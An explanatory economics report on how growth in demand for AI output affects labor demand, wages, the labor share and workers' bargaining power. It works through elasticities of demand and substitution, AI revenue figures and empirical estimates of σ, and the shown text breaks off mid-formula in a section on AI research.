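# When demand for AI output booms, who gains the bargaining power?

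## Why more AI output need not mean more human leverage

AI output means the goods and services that AI systems produce wholly or largely by themselves, such as translated contracts, answered customer queries or working software, but not the computing used to produce them. Demand for AI output can grow quickly when AI makes a product cheaper or better. Whether the people who work with AI gain from that growth is an old question in labor economics, because employers have been buying machines that replace some work and create other work for more than two centuries. Economists approach it by tracing demand from the final product back to the people, machines and computing that make it.

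The Swedish "buy now, pay later" lender Klarna shows that a company's sales can grow while its staff shrinks. Its revenue grew 108 percent in the three years to the third quarter of 2025 while its operating expenses rose 2 percent, according to Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025). Over about the same period, its headcount fell from about 5,527 to 2,907, as Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reported. Klarna stopped hiring and used AI in place of the people who left, and the pay of those who stayed rose by nearly 60 percent. Those figures imply that total payroll fell about 16 percent and payroll per dollar of revenue fell about 60 percent. Revenue is only a rough stand-in for AI output here, since a lender also grows by signing up customers. Klarna also still lost $95 million in the last of those quarters.

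Suppose a translation company adopts AI, cuts its prices and doubles its sales. Its staff do two kinds of work, execution and oversight. Execution produces a first version of an output, here the draft translation. Oversight means directing the AI, or checking, approving or taking responsibility for its output.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents per month | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
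| Execution hours per document | 0.8 | 0.1 | −88% |
| Oversight hours per document | 0.2 | 0.25 | +25% |
| Total execution hours | 800 | 200 | −75% |
| Total oversight hours | 200 | 500 | +150% |
| All human hours | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |

Output, execution and oversight need separate forecasts because different things drive them. Output depends on how buyers respond to the new price. Execution hours depend on how much of the drafting AI can take over and at what cost. Oversight hours depend on how often the AI makes mistakes, what a mistake costs, and who is legally responsible. If the company later checks only one document in five, oversight falls from 500 hours to 100 and total hours fall to 300, even though customers are buying as much as before.

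### The basic terms

Derived demand is demand for an input, such as labor, that exists because buyers want the product it helps make. The idea comes from Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), which uses bread as an example. People want bread directly, but they want flour mills and ovens only because these help make it. If a bakery needs one hour of a baker's time for every 50 loaves, an order for 500 more loaves requires ten more hours of the baker's time. This holds only if the time needed per loaf stays the same, and AI changes how much labor each unit of output needs.

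Two numbers measure how strongly buyers and employers react when AI gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand, η (eta), is the percentage rise in the quantity of the final product people buy when its price falls by one percent. A 10 percent price cut raises sales by about 20 percent if η is 2 and by about 5 percent if η is 0.5. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs firms use when their relative price changes by one percent. If AI becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human work, firms with a σ of 0.5 use about 5 percent more AI per human hour, and firms with a σ of 1.5 use about 15 percent more.

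Two forces affect employment. The scale effect is the change in labor demand from producing more or less output, and it is larger when η is high. The substitution effect is the change from using a different mix of people and AI to produce the same output, and it is larger when σ is high. At the translation company, doubling output with the old methods would have added 1,000 hours, but the new mix of people and AI removed 1,300.

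### Why σ = 1 divides a rising labor share from a falling one

The labor share is the fraction of income in a sector or an economy that goes to workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official figures showing that the US labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019.

To see where σ comes in, take a sector with only two inputs, AI and labor. What firms spend on AI, relative to what they spend on wages, is the relative price of AI multiplied by the relative quantity. Suppose the price of AI halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, firms use twice as much AI per human hour, the halved price and the doubled quantity cancel out, and the labor share stays where it was. If σ is below 1, firms use more AI but less than twice as much, so AI's part of total spending shrinks and labor's grows. If σ is above 1, they use more than twice as much, and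 labor's part shrinks. When σ stays constant, the relation is

spending on AI ÷ wages = c × (r/w)^(1 − σ)

where r is the price of a unit of AI, w is the hourly wage and c is a constant. The exponent is zero at σ = 1, which is why the price drops out there. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

Small differences in σ add up when prices keep falling. The next table starts from a labor share of 60 percent, which *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives as roughly labor's share of value added in industrialized economies today. It then shows the effect of halving the relative price of AI once, and of halving it ten times, which cuts it about a thousandfold.

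| σ | Labor share after one halving | Labor share after ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | 68% | 98% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 (gross substitutes) | 51% | 4% |

The values in the left-hand column are not extreme. Autor and Kausik note that numerous studies put σ between labor and capital at 0.5 to 1.5, on both sides of the dividing line. But those studies mostly measured older kinds of machinery, and nobody knows whether σ would stay constant through a thousandfold fall in price.

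The dividing line applies only to the labor share. Whether hours of work in a sector rise or fall depends on how σ compares with η. Average hourly pay equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour, so if the share falls from 60 to 50 percent while output per hour rises from $100 to $150, pay rises from $60 to $75. Autor and Kausik estimate that something similar has already happened in the US, with the falling labor share accounting for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their estimate assumes competitive markets. They would expect wages to fall along with the labor share where companies use market power to lower it.

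### Bargaining power

Bargaining power is distinct from all of these quantities. It is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by going without you, and it depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets if they reach no agreement.

Suppose a reviewer at the translation company could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, and the company could replace each hour of her work with an automated check plus insurance against errors for $60. Any wage between $40 and $60 leaves both better off than parting ways, and an even split of the gain gives her $50. If the automated check improves and the cost of replacing her falls to $44, an even split gives her only $42, although she does the same work just as well and the company may need more of it. A boom can also help her. If rival firms start offering reviewers $55 while replacing her still costs the company $60,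 the even split rises to $57.50. Predicting her wage therefore requires a forecast of what she and the company could each do without the other, as well as a forecast of her hours.

### Three things people mean by leverage

Leverage is people's ability to influence what AI-driven production does and who benefits from it, through work, ownership, purchases or law. In discussions of AI, the word usually means good pay, the ability to stop production by withholding work, or the ability to decide what is produced. Arguments about whether people will "keep their leverage" often go wrong because one side means pay and the other means control.

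Even pay is an incomplete measure of who gains, because wages and employment can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that looked equally exposed to computers forty years ago. Accounting clerks' wages have since risen 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent while their employment grew 175 percent. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the software took over. Accounting programs removed filing and basic arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations, which fewer people can do. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Although each accounting clerk earned more, the total wages employers paid to accounting clerks fell by about 5 percent, while the total paid to inventory clerks more than doubled.

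Workers' ability to stop production has little to do with how much of a firm's income goes to wages. Suppose the law requires a sworn translator to sign every contract the translation company delivers, and the company employs three. Their salaries may be 2 percent of its costs, but if they refuse to sign, nothing goes out. If the law then changes so that software may certify translations, the three might keep their salaries for years under existing contracts, but a strike would no longer halt the work and would cost the company almost nothing. Conversely, warehouse staff whom an employer could replace one at a time within a week may still be able to close the warehouse if they all walk out together.

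Deciding what gets produced is another kind of power. The sworn translators can block a delivery, but they do not choose which documents the company takes on. Owners, large customers and governments do that, and people can have a say through any of them without doing the work themselves. Norway, as Autor and Kausik point out, puts its oil profits into a sovereign wealth fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens, though very few of them work on an oil rig. But Autor and Thompson fear that a democracy in which most citizens no longer earn a living from work might not survive for long. If it did not, people would lose their influence over production some time after they lost their wages.

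### Where economists disagree

Some economists expect people to remain the scarce input. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human capacity to verify AI's work will limit growth as execution becomes cheap. Autor and Thompson argue that expertise keeps its value as long as it stays scarce, though they also describe a future in which human labor loses all scarcity value. Others expect nearly all income to go to compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI systems. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives that result for an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, though wages stay above zero. Anton Korinek has modeled a harsher outcome in which wages fall below subsistence. A third view is that institutions matter more than technology. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute (2026), a US think tank, see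 excess employer power as the root cause of workers' troubles and want policy to address it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different periods and different steps between the sale of AI output and a worker's wage. Human checking could be scarce and well paid for a decade, then lose its value as AI learns to check itself. Employers with enough power could also hold down the pay of people whose work is scarce. A forecast therefore has to assess each step separately.

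### The steps of the forecast

1. Separate growth in AI output from growth in demand for labor, by estimating how much more buyers will take at the new price and setting the scale effect against the substitution effect.
2. Choose a value of σ that suits the work in question. An estimate from factory machinery may be a poor guide to AI that writes software.
3. Forecast the demand for oversight separately from execution, including the chance that AI takes over part of the checking.
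4. Convert labor demand into bargaining power, using the outside options of workers and employers and the institutions that set pay.
5. Identify who else gains from the boom: owners of chips and compute, AI companies, or customers who pay lower prices.
6. Test the forecast against what has happened in software work, where people use AI heavily, and in the wider labor market.
7. Extend the forecast to AI that can do all economically useful work, where there may be no task left that only people can do.
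8. Count the leverage that people hold as owners, buyers and voters, which does not depend on anyone needing their labor.

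## Separating growth in AI output from growth in demand for labor

Reports of an AI boom usually count tokens or dollars. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge for the tokens a model reads and writes. Neither count measures how many finished goods and services reach buyers. At the translation company, "growth in AI" could mean growth in any of four things.

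| Measure | At the translation company | How it can grow without more finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | The model works through more steps for each document |
| AI company revenue | The bill from the AI supplier | The company switches to a more expensive model |
| Intermediate work | Draft translations | Staff order several drafts and keep one |
| Finished products | Documents delivered to customers | It cannot, since this is the finished work |

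A forecast of labor demand should use finished products wherever the figures exist, because customers pay for those and companies hire people to deliver them. The other three measures can grow much faster. For example, programmers can use AI to write far more code without releasing many more programs.

Measures of AI growth can differ greatly. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reports Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while the quality-adjusted quantity of AI services, which is not a count of finished products, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Spending therefore multiplied by about 2.4 each year and quantity by about 21, which implies that the cost of a unit of constant quality fell by nearly 90 percent a year.

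### AI revenue in late 2026

The best-known revenue figures are run rates, which extend the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. Those numbers come from anonymous sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

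Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). The run rate is a fifth higher than four quarters at that level, which would total about $67 billion. Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

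Estimates of what buyers spend on AI vary widely. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees outside farming gives about $280 billion for the US. In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar puts spending on generative AI at $110 billion worldwide, excluding China, for the year to June 2026. The two estimates cover different countries, periods and kinds of AI. Adding up sellers' revenue would not give a reliable total either, because a coding tool such as Cursor pays part of its revenue to the companies whose models it uses, and a simple sum would count that money twice.

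None of these figures shows whether firms need more workers. A company that replaces $60,000 of wages with $6,000 of AI adds $6,000 to AI spending, and so does a company that buys the same AI for a new hire.

### Cheaper tokens and the Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. The Jevons paradox is a rise in the total use of a resource after an improvement that reduces the amount each job needs. If a new model needs half as much computing per query, total computing rises only if the number of queries more than doubles. If prices follow costs, that requires a price elasticity of demand for AI above 1, which is also the condition for total spending on AI to rise when its price falls.

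*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this market. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models, and checks many of its findings against the records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price buyers paid stayed fairly flat during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens read and $2 to $4 per million tokens written, because buyers kept moving to better models.

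Measuring how buyers respond to price is difficult because better models cost more and also attract more customers. A comparison that ignores most differences in quality gives an elasticity of only 0.55. To hold quality constant, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-source model, which anyone with enough computing power can download and offer to customers. A host whose price was 1 percent lower sold about 1.1 percent more tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so the data are compatible with an elasticity between about 0.7 and about 1.5.

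Even 1.1 probably overstates the response of the whole market. A host that cuts its price takes customers from rivals, but if all hosts cut prices together, sales can grow only through new uses. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably does not operate in the short run. They leave the long run open, since firms need time to find uses for cheap AI and token sales have grown enormously from year to year.

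Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the paradox is already happening. He points out that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The spending figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from an index that, according to the trading firm Citadel Securities, tracks the price and mix of tokens. The index can therefore rise because buyers choose more expensive models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives an elasticity of 1.42, but that number comes from a simulated market in which the price halves, and it depends on the simulation's assumptions.

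Korinek and McKelvey's estimates are better evidence for a long-run effect. If only the price had changed, a 2.4-fold rise in spending alongside a price fall of nearly 90 percent would imply an elasticity of about 1.4. But models also became able to do new kinds of work in those two years, so buyers would have wanted more AI output even at a constant price.

List prices for AI models do not all move in the same direction. In July 2026 Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, and five days later OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, as Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI*. The useful price for a labor forecast is the cost of a given piece of work, such as one acceptable draft of a contract. If a new model costs twice as much per token but produces the draft on the first attempt when the old model needed three, the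 draft costs a third less.

### From tokens to the final product

The elasticity of demand for tokens is distinct from η, the elasticity of demand for the final product, because the translation company's demand for tokens comes from its customers' demand for translations. Suppose tokens make up 5 percent of the cost of a translation contract and their price falls by 10 percent. The contract becomes 0.5 percent cheaper, and if η is 1.5, the company sells 0.75 percent more contracts.

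Token purchases could still rise by 20 percent because the company uses cheap tokens to replace hours of drafting, and it would need slightly fewer people. Anyone who mistook that increase for growth in demand for translations would wrongly expect the company to hire.

### The η-versus-σ test

Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers the demand for labor depends on how η compares with σ. The derivation assumes a sector that uses only AI and labor, with a constant hourly wage. Doubling both inputs doubles output, and competition makes firms pass on all their savings to customers. Let s be AI's share of total cost, and let the price of AI fall by 1 percent.

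1. The cost of the product falls by s percent. If AI is 40 percent of the cost, a 1 percent saving on AI is a 0.4 percent saving overall. Firms save a little more by changing their mix of AI and people, but for a small price change that extra saving is negligible.
2. Customers buy s × η percent more. With an unchanged mix, firms would need s × η percent more labor to produce it. This is the scale effect.
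3. Firms also change the mix. By the definition of σ, the ratio of AI to labor rises by σ percent. Output per document has to stay the same, so the added AI must make up exactly for the lost labor, with each input counting in proportion to its share of cost. Labor per unit of output therefore falls by s × σ percent, and AI per unit rises by (1 − s) × σ percent. This is the substitution effect.
4. Adding the scale and substitution effects gives the result:

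change in labor demand = s × (η − σ) percent

Labor demand rises if η exceeds σ and falls if σ exceeds η. AI's share of cost affects the size of the change but not its direction.

Suppose AI is 40 percent of cost, its price falls by 10 percent and η is 1.5. The product becomes 4 percent cheaper and output rises by about 6 percent, whatever σ is. The table shows what happens to labor.

| σ | Scale effect | Substitution effect | Labor demand | AI use | Labor's share of cost (60% before) |
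|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +6% | −2.4% | +3.6% | +9.6% | 61.0% |
| 1.2 | +6% | −4.8% | +1.2% | +13.2% | 59.5% |
| 1.5 | +6% | −6% | 0% | +15% | 58.8% |
| 2.5 | +6% | −10% | −4% | +21% | 56.4% |

At a σ of 1.2, people work more hours but receive a smaller share of the money. This happens whenever σ lies between 1 and η, so a falling labor share doesn't necessarily mean that a sector needs fewer people.

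The output column would be the same in every row, so a forecaster cannot tell from output growth alone which row describes the sector. Growth in AI use is not enough either, unless η is already known. The effects on AI in steps 2 and 3 add up to an increase in AI use of s × η + (1 − s) × σ percent for a 1 percent fall in the price of AI. The elasticity of demand for AI is therefore a weighted average of η and σ, and very different sectors can have the same average.

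| | Legal translation | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of cost | 40% | 40% |
| η | 2 | 0.5 |
| σ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Elasticity of demand for AI | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Labor demand after a 10% fall in AI's price | +6% | −4% |

The numbers for both sectors are invented, but an AI supplier could not use its sales to tell such sectors apart. Even if the elasticity of 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues estimated held for the whole market, labor demand could still rise or fall.

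These results also depend on firms passing on their savings. If firms in the 40 percent example keep half the savings as profit, the product becomes only 2 percent cheaper and output rises by 3 percent. At a σ of 0.6, labor demand then grows by 0.6 percent instead of 3.6 percent, and at a σ of 1.2 it falls. A firm with no serious competitors may not lower its price at all, in which case cheaper AI reduces its demand for labor at any σ above zero.

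The wage will also change if the sector is large. When demand for labor falls, pay tends to fall too, which saves some jobs. Much of the gain from rising demand goes into higher pay when few people have the skills.

#### Why the formula fails for large changes

The formula treats s as constant, but s changes as AI gets cheaper. When σ is above 1, AI takes up a growing share of cost, so each further price cut has a larger effect. The extra saving from changing the mix also stops being negligible. If σ and η themselves stay constant, the exact result is

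new labor demand ÷ old labor demand = c^(σ − η), with c = [s × r^(1 − σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1 − σ))

where r is the new price of AI as a fraction of the old one, c is the new cost of the product as a fraction of the old one, and σ is not exactly 1. The next table compares the two calculations for a 90 percent fall in the price of AI, again with s at 40 percent at the start and η at 1.5.

| σ | Labor demand, simple formula | Labor demand, exact | Output, exact |
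|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +32% | +86% | 2.8 times as large |
| 2.5 | −36% | −82% | 13 times as large |

The effect has the same direction in both calculations, but the simple formula badly understates its size. Output grows most in the sector that loses four fifths of its working hours, because AI that easily replaces people also makes the product much cheaper. A boom in output is therefore not evidence that jobs are safe.

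σ and η will not stay constant through such a large change. Customers who already have all the translations they want will respond less to the next price cut, and σ may jump once AI can do a whole job without help. A careful forecaster works in small steps, for example one for each 10 percent fall in the price of AI, and updates s, η and σ before each step.

### When buyers want more at unchanged prices

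Output can also grow because customers want more of a product at the price they already pay. A new law might require companies to translate every contract with a foreign supplier. If the prices of AI and labor stay the same as the translation company expands, it has no reason to change its mix of the two. To produce 10 percent more translations, it then needs 10 percent more of every input, including labor.

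AI computing may not meet that condition. Tunguz quotes Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, as saying that cloud GPUs, the rented chips that run most AI, were sold out. Suppose the extra demand for translations raises the price of AI by 5 percent, with s at 40 percent and η at 1.5. The product becomes 2 percent more expensive, which cuts output growth by 3 points, to 7 percent. If σ is 2.5, labor demand grows by 12 percent, because the company gives people some of the work that AI would otherwise have done. If σ is 0.6, it grows by 8.2 percent. The workers whom AI can most easily replace therefore gain the most from a chip shortage while it lasts.

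Most sectors will see growing demand and cheaper AI at the same time, and for small changes a forecaster can add their effects on labor demand. With a σ of 2.5, the 10 percent fall in the price of AI reduced labor demand by 4 percent. If customers wanted 4 percent more output at unchanged prices, total hours would stay level.

When AI improves, growth in AI output is easy to mistake for growth in demand for labor. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the quarter in which it launched a model at twice its predecessor's price, which in the token market looks like buyers wanting more at higher prices. But if a new model does more work per dollar, AI has in effect become cheaper for the firms that buy the tokens, and their staff face the full substitution effect. Demand for all inputs, including labor, rises together when customers want more of what those firms sell, such as translations, software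 or insurance. The size of that increase can be found by estimating how much more customers would have bought if AI had stayed as it was.

### Wages and the labor share in the whole economy

The test so far covers a single sector, but people who lose hours in one sector look for work in others. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy where only formal firms use AI and about half of all workers have informal jobs, without legal protection or benefits. It simulates a 1 percent fall in the price of imported AI. When AI easily replaces formal workers, demand for formal labor weakens and more people depend on informal work, so total employment could hold steady while the terms of work get worse. When AI and formal workers are complements, formal employment, wages and investment all grow.

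For the economy as a whole, the most useful result comes from Yango, who models the combined effects of AI and an aging population. Firms in the model use physical capital (buildings and machines), labor and AI capital. Leaving out some notation for individual firms, they produce

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φA)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where Y is output, K is physical capital, H is hours of work, A is the stock of AI, φ is AI's productivity and α is the share of production costs that goes to physical capital. Yango sets α at 0.33 and σ at 2. The value of σ is an assumption, set above most estimates for older kinds of capital.

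Yango then adds AI while holding physical capital and hours constant. At these settings, AI accounts for about 21 percent of what firms spend on AI and labor together. A 10 percent increase in the stock of AI raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent. Because the wage grows more slowly than output, the labor share falls by 1.03 percent of its initial value, from about 53.2 to 52.6 percent.

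The labor share falls if σ is above 1, just as in a single sector, but the wage falls only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3.

| σ | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Rises | Rises |
| Between 1 and about 3 | Rises | Falls |
| Above about 3 | Falls | Falls |

The wage threshold is the same comparison of η with σ. In Yango's model, labor and AI together produce a bundle of work, which firms combine with buildings and machines to make the final product. The bundle takes the place of the product in the sector test, and η measures how much more of it firms use when it becomes 1 percent cheaper. If G is the quantity of the bundle, an additional unit of it is worth

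(1 − α) × (K/G)^α

With K fixed, using 1 percent more of the bundle lowers the value of another unit by α percent, because more people and AI share the same buildings and machines. So if the price of the bundle falls 1 percent, firms use 1/α percent more of it, or about 3 percent. This means η is 1/α, and firms want more labor at the current wage if 1/α exceeds σ. Yango holds hours constant, so firms cannot get the extra labor and bid up the wage instead.

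The threshold of 3 assumes that physical capital stays fixed. In the long run, investors can add buildings and machines until the return on them falls back to its original level. K then grows in step with the bundle, additional units of the bundle keep their value, and η becomes infinite. AI then raises the wage at any finite σ, and the 10 percent increase in AI raises it by about 1 percent instead of 0.35 percent. When σ is 2, the labor share still falls by as much as before. In this model, falling wages are therefore much less likely than a falling labor share once physical capital has had time to adjust.

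When AI becomes more productive in Yango's simulation, the stock of physical capital shrinks in the short run because savers move money from buildings and machines into AI. A 1 percent fall in physical capital lowers the wage by α percent, or 0.33 percent, which would cancel nearly all of the 0.35 percent gain from adding 10 percent more AI.

Yango also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between physical capital and the bundle of labor and AI is 1. Yango shows that in general the wage threshold is this elasticity divided by physical capital's share of income. With a share of 0.33, the threshold is 3.6 if the elasticity is 1.2 and 2.4 if it is 0.8. To show that σ is unlikely to reach 3, Yango cites estimates of 0.4 to 0.6 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in general. But if those estimates apply to substitution between physical capital and the bundle, the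 wage threshold drops to between 1.2 and 1.8. Yango's σ of 2 would then be above the threshold, and wages would fall until investment in physical capital caught up.

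## Choosing an estimate of how easily AI replaces human work

The η-versus-σ test requires a value for σ, but nobody has measured one directly for AI and human work across a whole economy. Economists have instead measured how easily factories replace workers with machinery, how firms respond to cheaper computers, and how AI companies divide their budgets between researchers and computing. Forecasters have to choose among these estimates, and their choice often determines the forecast.

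Most of the estimates rest on the same comparison. An economist finds firms, places or years in which labor became more expensive relative to machines, and checks how much more machinery firms then used per hour of work. The equation is

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is the amount of machinery, L is hours of work, w is the wage and r is the cost of using a machine. Taking logarithms (ln) turns ratios into approximate percentage changes, which is why σ appears as a simple multiplier.

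The method gives wrong estimates when something other than price changes at the same time. If machines become more useful while they become cheaper, firms buy more of them for both reasons, but the equation counts the whole increase as an effect of price. This problem is severe for AI, because its prices and abilities have changed together every few months.

### Estimates from earlier machines

Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) compared US factories in areas with high and low wages. They then estimated a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole, allowing for customers who move from labor-heavy factories to machine-heavy ones. Michael Knoblach and co-authors (2020) combined the results of 77 US studies in a meta-regression, a statistical method for explaining why studies disagree, and estimated a long-run σ of 0.45 to 0.87.

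The best-known estimate above 1 comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014). In data on 59 countries, labor shares fell more where the price of machines, computers and other investment goods fell more, which implies a σ of about 1.25. Comparing countries over decades captures slow changes that comparing factories can miss. But the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that lowered labor shares in the countries where investment goods became cheaper.

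Computers and software are closer to AI than factory machinery is, but studies of them disagree. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) covers nine industries in twelve countries, eleven of them European. It estimates a σ of 0.54 between all capital and labor, 0.82 between information and communication technology (ICT) and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) also uses European data. It finds a σ above 1 between labor and a combination of ICT and intellectual property, and below 1 between labor and traditional capital.

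Part of the disagreement may arise because Bontadini and colleagues compare ICT with everything else a firm uses, including other machines. They also warn that official statistics miss much of what firms spend on cloud computing and understate how fast AI improves. They expect both errors to make their estimates too low.

A study that covers the years of generative AI may not estimate how easily AI replaces human work. *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI* (Katz and Jung) analyzes 67 countries and measures AI use by visits to six chatbot websites. Its results imply a σ of 0.63 before ChatGPT and 0.58 afterwards, but this σ measures substitution between workers and physical capital. AI enters the equations only as something that may make workers more productive.

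### Estimates for AI itself

Two recent studies come closer. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate a σ of 0.89 for the US between AI capital and a bundle of skilled labor and equipment. Their standard error is small, and the estimate stays between roughly 0.83 and 0.96 after they allow for uncertainty in the numbers they took from other studies. A larger uncertainty comes from what they measured. Data on AI chips cover too few years, so they used computers and peripherals as a stand-in, and most of those machines have never run AI. The other input also contains equipment, so 0.89 is not the σ between AI and skilled workers alone.

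*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing power, and gets either 2.58 or about zero. The table lists these results with the older ones.

| Study | Technology | Inputs compared | Data and period | Method | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval | Earlier machines | Capital and labor | US factories, 1972–2007 | Wage differences between areas | 0.5–0.7 |
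| Knoblach and co-authors | Earlier machines | Capital and labor | 77 studies of the US | Meta-regression | 0.45–0.87 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Earlier machines | Capital and labor | 59 countries, 1975–2012 | Trends in labor shares and investment prices | 1.25 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Earlier machines, including computers | ICT and all other inputs | 12 countries, 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 | Changes in cost shares and prices | 0.82 |
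| Jerbashian | Earlier machines, including computers | ICT with intellectual property, and labor | European countries | Production function | Above 1 |
| Katz and Jung | All physical capital | Capital and labor | 67 countries, 2017–2025 | Production function | 0.63, then 0.58 |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | Computers as a stand-in for AI | AI capital, and skilled labor with equipment | US, with AI-specific data from 2013 | Production function, prices and income shares | 0.89 |
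| Whitfill and Wu | AI research | Compute and researchers | Four AI companies, 2014–2024 | Ratios of inputs and prices | 2.58 or about 0 |

Yango's assumed σ of 2 is higher than every number in the table except 2.58. Most of the others are below 1, where cheaper machines raise the labor share, but they mostly apply to technology that could not write a contract or a program.

### Compute and researchers at four AI companies

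Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI could speed up its own development without more computing power. That depends on whether extra research effort can make up for a shortage of computing power. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their average pay, the computing power used in research and the rental price of AI chips.

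Their first model is the basic equation with research compute in place of machinery. Compute became far cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives the σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34).

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments on roughly the scale of the newest models, rather than a given amount of compute. Each experiment therefore takes more compute as the models grow, and the number a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. This version gives a σ of −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring another researcher without running more experiments adds nothing.

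The same facts can support both results. Suppose that researchers' pay stays level, the price of compute halves, the newest model takes ten times as much compute to train, and a company gives each researcher ten times as much compute. If the input is compute, its price relative to pay halved while use per researcher rose tenfold, so σ is ln 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 3.3. If the input is experiments, each one costs five times as much because it uses ten times the compute at half the price, but each researcher runs as many as before, so σ is zero.

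The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, but the second model is supposed to measure how companies vary that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong for this reason.

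The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It drops to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, if the data start in 2020. Calculating the cost of compute another way lowers it to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers gross complements. The second model gives values between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the checks, but all of them keep the constant ratio except one, which recalculates research compute.

Both numbers estimate σ between compute and research labor, not between AI and people. The compute in these data runs experiments, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research work before 2025. In their theory, a sufficiently advanced AI is a perfect substitute for a human researcher. Even if σ were zero, so that research always needed both compute and labor, AI could supply the labor. Compute would then be the scarce input, and human researchers would gain nothing from the scarcity.

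#### Later work on AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, 2026) separates the compute that runs experiments from the compute that runs AI researchers. It also lets elasticities change, because an input that is plentiful now can become the bottleneck later. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much of their research budget goes to people, data, experiments and running AI models. Those figures would replace the assumed one-to-three ratio.

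Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the replacement of researchers by AI. Research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. AI and people are perfect substitutes in the tasks AI can do, but research needs all the tasks, and Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 between them. However much AI is available, the tasks left to people then limit total research to

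L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

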